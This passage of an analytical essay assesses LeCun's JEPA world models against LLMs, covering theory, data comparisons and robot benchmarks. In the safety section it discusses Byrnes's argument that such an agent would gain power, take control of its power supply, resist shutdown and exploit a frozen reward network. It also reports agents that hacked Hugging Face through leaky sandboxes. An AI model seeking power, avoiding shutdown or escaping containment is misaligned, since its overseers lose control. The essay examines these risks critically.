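They suppose that the world has hidden variables z, such as the angles of a robot's joints, and that some unknown process turns them into camera images. The encoder sees only the images. Let h(z) be the representation that comes out at the end. The hidden variables must be independent of one another, their overall distribution must stay the same over time, and any random change must simply add to a predictable part. For the main result, they also assume that the variables are Gaussian and evolve as

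z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where z′ is the next state, η is fresh Gaussian noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how similar successive states are.

In the version they analyse, LeJEPA's training makes h(z) and h(z′) as close as possible while keeping h(z) Gaussian. They prove that the best solution is always h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection, so the encoder recovers all the true variables apart from the choice of axes. Any curvature in the representation makes the loss worse, because curved features are less predictable from one state to the next. When ρ is 0.9, a feature that is linear in the true variables has a correlation of 0.9 between one state and the next, while a purely quadratic feature has 0.81 and a cubic one about 0.73. If training stops a little short of the optimum, the recovery is only a little off.

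A second theorem shows that, among worlds that meet the first three conditions, only Gaussian ones guarantee that the best representation is linear in the true variables. This is a serious restriction, because many things a robot needs to know are far from Gaussian. A door is locked or unlocked, a joint has a hard stop, and objects that touch don't move independently. Klindt and colleagues reply that task-relevant variables are often sums of many small influences, which tends to make them Gaussian, but they call such points "arguments rather than evidence".

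In their own experiment, the researchers trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the joint angles followed the Gaussian process, a linear function of the true angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the representation. When the arm was pursuing goals, the figure never exceeded 50%. Several assumptions failed at once in the second case, so the shape of the distribution may not be the only cause of the drop. Still, useful robots mostly pursue goals, and following the researchers' advice to collect data from something closer to random wandering could be expensive.

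The method can still work without the guarantee. On natural photographs, where nobody knows the true variables, a simple linear classifier using LeJEPA's representations identified features of the images with 67.7% accuracy, compared with 58.9% using those from DINO, an older method trained on the same photographs. But the theorem covers only how the encoder represents states, and the system must also learn the effects of actions.

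The researchers also proved that planning with a perfectly recovered representation gives the same plans as planning with the true variables, if the costs don't depend on the choice of axes. A penalty for one particular variable, like the one for landing on position 2, does depend on the axes, so engineers would first have to work out which direction in the representation stands for position. With a linear map, a modest number of labelled examples should be enough to find that direction, so the theorem would be useful for safety if its assumptions held.

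### Is objective-driven AI safe by design?

In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) called systems of this kind "Objective-Driven AI". He claimed they would be safe and steerable, because they act only to lower their costs and engineers decide those costs. An LLM's good behaviour comes from training, and an unusual prompt can undo it. LeCun's agent would check every plan against its guardrails before acting. The intrinsic cost must be immutable to stop the agent's behaviour from drifting, and LeCun warned against giving the configurator too much freedom to adjust it.

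This argument has some merit, because engineers could inspect the cost functions and change them without retraining the world model. In a factory, they can often measure what they want to prevent, such as too much force on a part, and test the model's predictions about it. It is much less clear how to write a cost function for harming people.

Steven Byrnes (2023) argued in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that LeCun's suggestions for the intrinsic cost would probably produce a dangerous agent. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like designs and shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how advanced AI will work. He first objects to the drives LeCun lists, including hunger, pain and curiosity. If a low battery raises the intrinsic cost, and a capable agent predicts that people might not recharge it, then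 a plan to control its own power supply will score well. Removing those drives isn't enough, because almost any goal, even designing a better solar cell, is easier to achieve if the agent gains power and avoids being switched off.

LeCun also lists kinder drives, such as finding human pain unpleasant. Byrnes's second objection is that nobody knows how to code these. He guesses that engineers might have people label video for joy, praise and pain, train a network to predict the labels, then freeze it and make it part of the intrinsic cost. An agent could get excellent scores from this network by keeping people on a heroin drip while they thank it. More generally, the planner searches for whatever scores best, so it will tend to find situations where the frozen network is wrong. The critic has the same weakness when it judges plans unlike anything in its experience.

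One reader objected that the cost module would receive the agent's representations rather than raw video. Byrnes replied that this might ease one of the problems, but people would then have to label representations they can't interpret. He also asked how the cost module can stay fixed while its input representations keep changing as the agent learns, which is an engineering gap regardless of one's views on AI takeover.

 

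Other writers tried to fill the gap. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) suggests changes to the architecture, and a later proposal was to train the agent on the outputs of an LLM that models good conduct. It would be odd for a design meant to replace LLMs to rely on one, but LLMs have a lot of information about what people object to.

LeCun doesn't appear to have answered Byrnes directly. He has written elsewhere that alignment will be more manageable than many people claim, and that the matter is speculation until there is a design for human-level AI. If so, it is also too early to claim that his proposed design would be safe. In Scientific American, he and a co-author argued that intelligence doesn't by itself create a drive to dominate. That is compatible with Byrnes's argument, in which the agent seeks power only because power helps with its other goals.

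LeCun also treats the failures of current agents as ordinary engineering mistakes. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about recent incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. Better sandboxes would surely have helped, but he also said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", which is what Byrnes fears from an agent that minimises a badly chosen cost.

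## Learning from text compared with learning from the physical world

In a lecture that Brown University reported on, LeCun said today's AI systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". His best-known evidence that text cannot teach them enough is a comparison between what an LLM reads and what a small child sees.

### A four-year-old's data

LeCun worked through the comparison in March 2024, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. An LLM of that time trained on about 10¹³ tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. Reading it all would take a person 170,000 years at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun put the data rate of the optic nerve at 20 megabytes per second. The child has therefore taken in

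16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

which is more than 50 times the text. The 20 megabytes come from assuming a million nerve fibres per eye and 10 bytes per second for each fibre, according to the notes on LeCun's argument by Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*.

LeCun has since revised both totals. In a version quoted in *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, the text comes to 10¹⁴ bytes and the optic nerve carries "about one megabyte per second", so the child's total is also roughly 10¹⁴. The Next Web reported that he gave the same totals in Paris in July 2026. Training sets have grown, but most of the change comes from the lower rate for the optic nerve. That rate is probably more accurate than the earlier one. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, a post that checks his 2024 figures, cites an estimate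 of about 2 megabytes per second for both eyes.

In the new figures, a child no longer sees more data than a language model is trained on; the totals are equal. LeCun has kept his conclusion, but equal totals can't show that text provides too little data. His argument now depends on visual data being better for learning than text.

### Redundancy and blindness

Raw bytes are a poor measure of information. At 2 megabytes per second, an hour of staring at a blank wall counts as 7 gigabytes, or about 2,000 copies of *War and Peace*. Fridman raised a similar objection with LeCun, saying that language is already highly compressed because people have picked out what is worth saying.

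LeCun agrees that video is redundant but thinks this is an advantage, because self-supervised learning works only if the hidden part of the data is partly predictable from the rest. A perfectly compressed file looks like random noise, so a model could learn nothing from it. He is right, but text is also redundant, or LLMs would not work, and video of a blank wall is more redundant than either text or ordinary video. A learner needs patterns that are predictable but not trivial, and the number of bytes in a dataset does not measure how many of those it contains.

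People blind from birth are a harder problem for the comparison, because they reach full human intelligence without any of the data LeCun counts. One commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that any such comparison should include blind and deafblind people, and should also count the images that leading models train on. LeCun has a partial answer, having told Fridman that touch has a bandwidth similar to that of vision, and hearing a little less. Blind children also handle objects and find out what happens when they fall. Blindness is therefore stronger evidence against the need for video, LeCun's main training material, than against the need for contact with the physical world.

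LeCun also told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that a simulated one would do. This may concede more than he intended, because an LLM that learns software tasks by reinforcement acts in an environment and receives the results, which is a kind of grounding. LeCun could rightly reply that a file system is a far less rich environment than a kitchen, but that would leave open how rich the environment has to be.

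### What it takes to predict text

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, defended the opposite view in a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang. He argued that text is a product of the world and of the people who wrote it, so a model that keeps getting better at predicting text has to learn about both. His example was a detective novel with a complicated plot, in which the detective names the criminal on the last page. He said a model has to follow the clues to predict that name well.

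LeCun accepts much of this reasoning. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he spent at least ten years trying to predict video, hoping that a system trained this way would discover that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently. He was surprised that simple prediction worked so well for text. He told Fridman that a system can probably build a world model through prediction, but "most probably" not by predicting words. He and Sutskever therefore agree that prediction can force a model to understand, but disagree about whether text contains enough information for this to happen.

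Sutskever's argument is also most convincing for a nearly perfect predictor. A weaker one can rely on shortcuts, such as guessing that the criminal is the least likely suspect. One way to distinguish them is to use problems that the shortcuts can't solve. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, cited such problems in a debate with LeCun reported by The Decoder. Brown pointed out that LLMs solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were absent from their training data, and that researchers have found internal pathways for arithmetic that nobody programmed. He compared training to evolution, in which the simple rule of leaving more offspring produced very complicated organisms. His examples are good evidence that next-token prediction can produce more than imitation, but they are about mathematics, which LeCun now treats as a special case.

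LeCun had made a prediction about the physical world that is easier to check. In January 2022 he asked Fridman to imagine putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Anyone knows that the object will move too, but LeCun said he believed no text in the world explained this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, noted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 could easily reason about such things a year later. GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned the answer from discussions of LeCun's example, because nearly all of its pretraining data predated the interview.

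LeCun's prediction failed because text can imply a fact that nobody states. Many stories mention cups that spill when somebody bumps a table, and a model can infer the rule from them. By 2024 LeCun was making the weaker claim that there are probably more complex situations that an LLM has never encountered and could not judge. He may be right, but the claim includes no specific example to test. Predicting what a pushed object will do is also a different ability from controlling the hand that pushes it.

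### V-JEPA 2 and real robot arms

LeCun's approach has had some success with robots. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding patches and predicting their representations. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated remotely. The predictor learned how each movement of the gripper changes the scene, without labels for the arm's task or whether the attempt succeeded.

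To use the model, the researchers gave it a photograph of the goal. The planner sampled 800 possible movements, predicted the result of each, and kept those whose results came closest to the goal in representation space. It then sampled again around the best ones, for ten rounds, before each movement of the arm. The researchers tested this on arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that goes directly from images to actions, which they had fine-tuned on the same collection of robot data. These are the success rates from ten trials per lab:

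| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding the cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding the box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up the cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up the box and place it | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it, which is odd and shows how rough these percentages are. Its advantage over Octo is still large, but Octo is a small model without an LLM, so this comparison provides little evidence about robots that use one.

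The comparison with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, bears more directly on LeCun's argument. Cosmos had trained on 20 million hours of video, and Assran and colleagues adapted it to predict the effects of the arm's movements. In the one lab where they tested it, Cosmos reached target positions 80% of the time but never managed to pick up and place the cup or the box, which V-JEPA 2 did 80% and 50% of the time. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, even though Cosmos considered only a tenth as many candidates. This supports LeCun's view that generating every detail is a bad way to plan. It is weaker evidence that video generators cannot learn how objects behave, because Cosmos had fewer candidates to choose from and, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had tried to control a robot with it before.

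V-JEPA 2 also had a good deal of help from people, who divided up the task as in the Towers of Hanoi experiment. For picking up and placing an object, they supplied three photographs: the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The system switched from one to the next on a fixed schedule. Without these intermediate goals, the planner would have to look further ahead. Assran and colleagues give two reasons why that is hard, both of which LeCun had already raised as complaints about LLMs. Their predictor is autoregressive, so its errors accumulate, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with length.

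The million hours of video are about 60 times what a four-year-old has seen while awake, so this system does not match the child's efficiency either. But the training produced a good encoder. On a test of predicting what a cook will do one second later, the correct action was among the model's five best guesses 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for an earlier system that used an LLM with 8 billion parameters. The researchers also connected the encoder to an LLM, and the combination had the best results for its size on several video question-answering tests. LeCun's method might therefore end up providing LLMs with better video encoders instead of replacing them.

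### Small models and distant goals

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) showed that a world model of this kind can be as small as 15 million parameters. The model learns its encoder and predictor together in a few hours on one graphics processor. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which relies on a large pretrained image encoder.

The planning tests were all simulations. LeWorldModel beat DINO-WM at pushing a T-shaped block and at moving a two-jointed arm. It did slightly worse at moving a cube in 3D, and worse at the simplest task, finding the way between two rooms. The researchers suspect that the two-room world has too little variety for its representations to fit the high-dimensional bell curve that training pushes them towards.

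They also borrowed a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. When an object suddenly jumped to another place, the model's prediction error rose sharply. When an object changed colour, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. The model had evidently learned that position matters more than colour in these worlds, which is far short of knowing how everyday objects behave.

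LeWorldModel's plans work only over short distances. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) set goals 100 steps away in four simulated tasks, and LeWorldModel reached them 10.9% of the time. Their own system, also called LeWAM, reached them 46.2% of the time. It trains a world model together with a policy that learns from recorded behaviour which actions are likely to be useful. The policy proposes plans, and the world model helps to improve them. The planner needed good guesses about what to try as well as predictions. This combination fits LeCun's 2022 design, which includes a policy network, but it also resembles the way an LLM's probabilities narrow a search.

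World models of other kinds are unreliable too. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026) surveys 200 works, most on generative models. It describes objects that appear or vanish without cause, scenes whose geometry drifts over time, and identical actions that have different results. Only 5 of the 163 systems it classifies are JEPAs, so most of the field is still pursuing approaches that LeCun rejects.

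### Text models that resemble vision models

Minyoung Huh and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained only on text and models trained only on images represent things more similarly as they get larger. They proposed that both are converging on the same representation of the world, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The finding suggests that text carries more than a little information about the physical world, since otherwise the two kinds of model should represent things quite differently.

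Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, argue that next-token prediction is a very inefficient way to learn representations that agree with those of vision models. They trained a JEPA with 109 million parameters to give similar representations to different descriptions of the same web image. They then measured its agreement with a vision model on 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten captions that the JEPA placed nearest to its caption and the ten pictures that the vision model placed nearest to the picture. The score is the average share of the ten captions that belong to the ten pictures, which would be about .01 by chance.

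The JEPA scored .184 and Qwen2.5-72B, an LLM with 72 billion parameters, scored .154, meaning that about 1.8 of the ten neighbours matched for the JEPA and 1.5 for the LLM. A model of the JEPA's size that learned next-token prediction from the same texts scored only .111, so the training method made a difference. According to the researchers, next-token prediction uses part of the representation for style because the beginning and end of a document share their author's style as well as their subject, whereas two independent descriptions of one scene share only the scene.

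The result against the large LLM is less certain. A fourth run of the JEPA, with a different setting, scored .121, though the average of all four was still .168. More importantly, an image captioning model had written two of the three descriptions of each picture. The JEPA never saw an image, but it learned from text written by a model that had. In a smaller test, replacing these captions with a paraphrase made from text alone cut the score from .107 to .060.

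A high score also doesn't mean that a model can do anything useful. The JEPA can't answer a question or plan an action, while Qwen can attempt both. And since the highest-scoring model was trained only on text, the experiment suggests that text contains more information about the visual world than LLMs learn from it. This counts against next-token prediction, but it weakens the claim that text itself contains too little information.

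The paper also proves that, in an idealised setting, JEPAs trained separately on text and on images learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if their training pairs connect the same states of the world. The proof assumes that each description determines the state it describes. LeCun denies this when he says that language has too little bandwidth, and the paper acknowledges that a real caption covers only part of a photograph. The theorem also does not cover predictors that take an action as input, which a robot would need for planning.

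### Robots that start from other models

Other researchers build robots on the kinds of model that LeCun tells people to abandon. The company Physical Intelligence started from a model that combines language and vision, and trained it to also output movements. Its model π0.5, released in April 2025, cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it often made mistakes. V-JEPA 2 has not done anything so varied. The two systems were tested differently and trained on very different data, so this doesn't settle which approach is better, but π0.5 shows that a model built on an LLM can have some physical skill.

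Video generators are also becoming useful for robots. Fu and colleagues describe DreamZero, which starts from a pretrained video generator and predicts future frames together with the robot's actions. Fast-WAM also learns by predicting video, but it doesn't generate video while the robot is running, which avoids the delay that made Cosmos impractical. LeCun told Fridman that learning good representations by reconstructing images and video had been "a complete failure", and systems like these are the most direct test of that judgement.

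### Seeing and driving

Simple visual questions still cause LLMs trouble. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. LeCun would expect this of models that learn mainly from text. But the best five models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of a question. This drop supports a much milder version of what LeCun told Manyika, that an LLM can look brilliant and then "totally stupid" when a question changes slightly.

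Waymo's cars are a natural comparison for LeCun's example of a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours. They give more than half a million driverless rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The article also reports that California barred the cars from freeways in November 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

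A teenager with 20 hours of practice would probably have understood what the patrol cars were doing. LeCun expects a system without common sense to fail in unusual situations like this. On ordinary city streets, though, the teenager would be the more dangerous driver. Waymo has shown that a machine can drive more safely than people in familiar places, which is different from learning quickly or coping anywhere. This is also weak evidence about LLMs, because the system driving the car is not a chatbot.

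LeCun thinks a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours because of the 17 years already spent seeing and moving. V-JEPA 2 is an attempt to train a model in a similar way, with a million hours of video followed by 62 hours of robot data. So far, it can make a robot move a cup across a table when people give it pictures of the steps.
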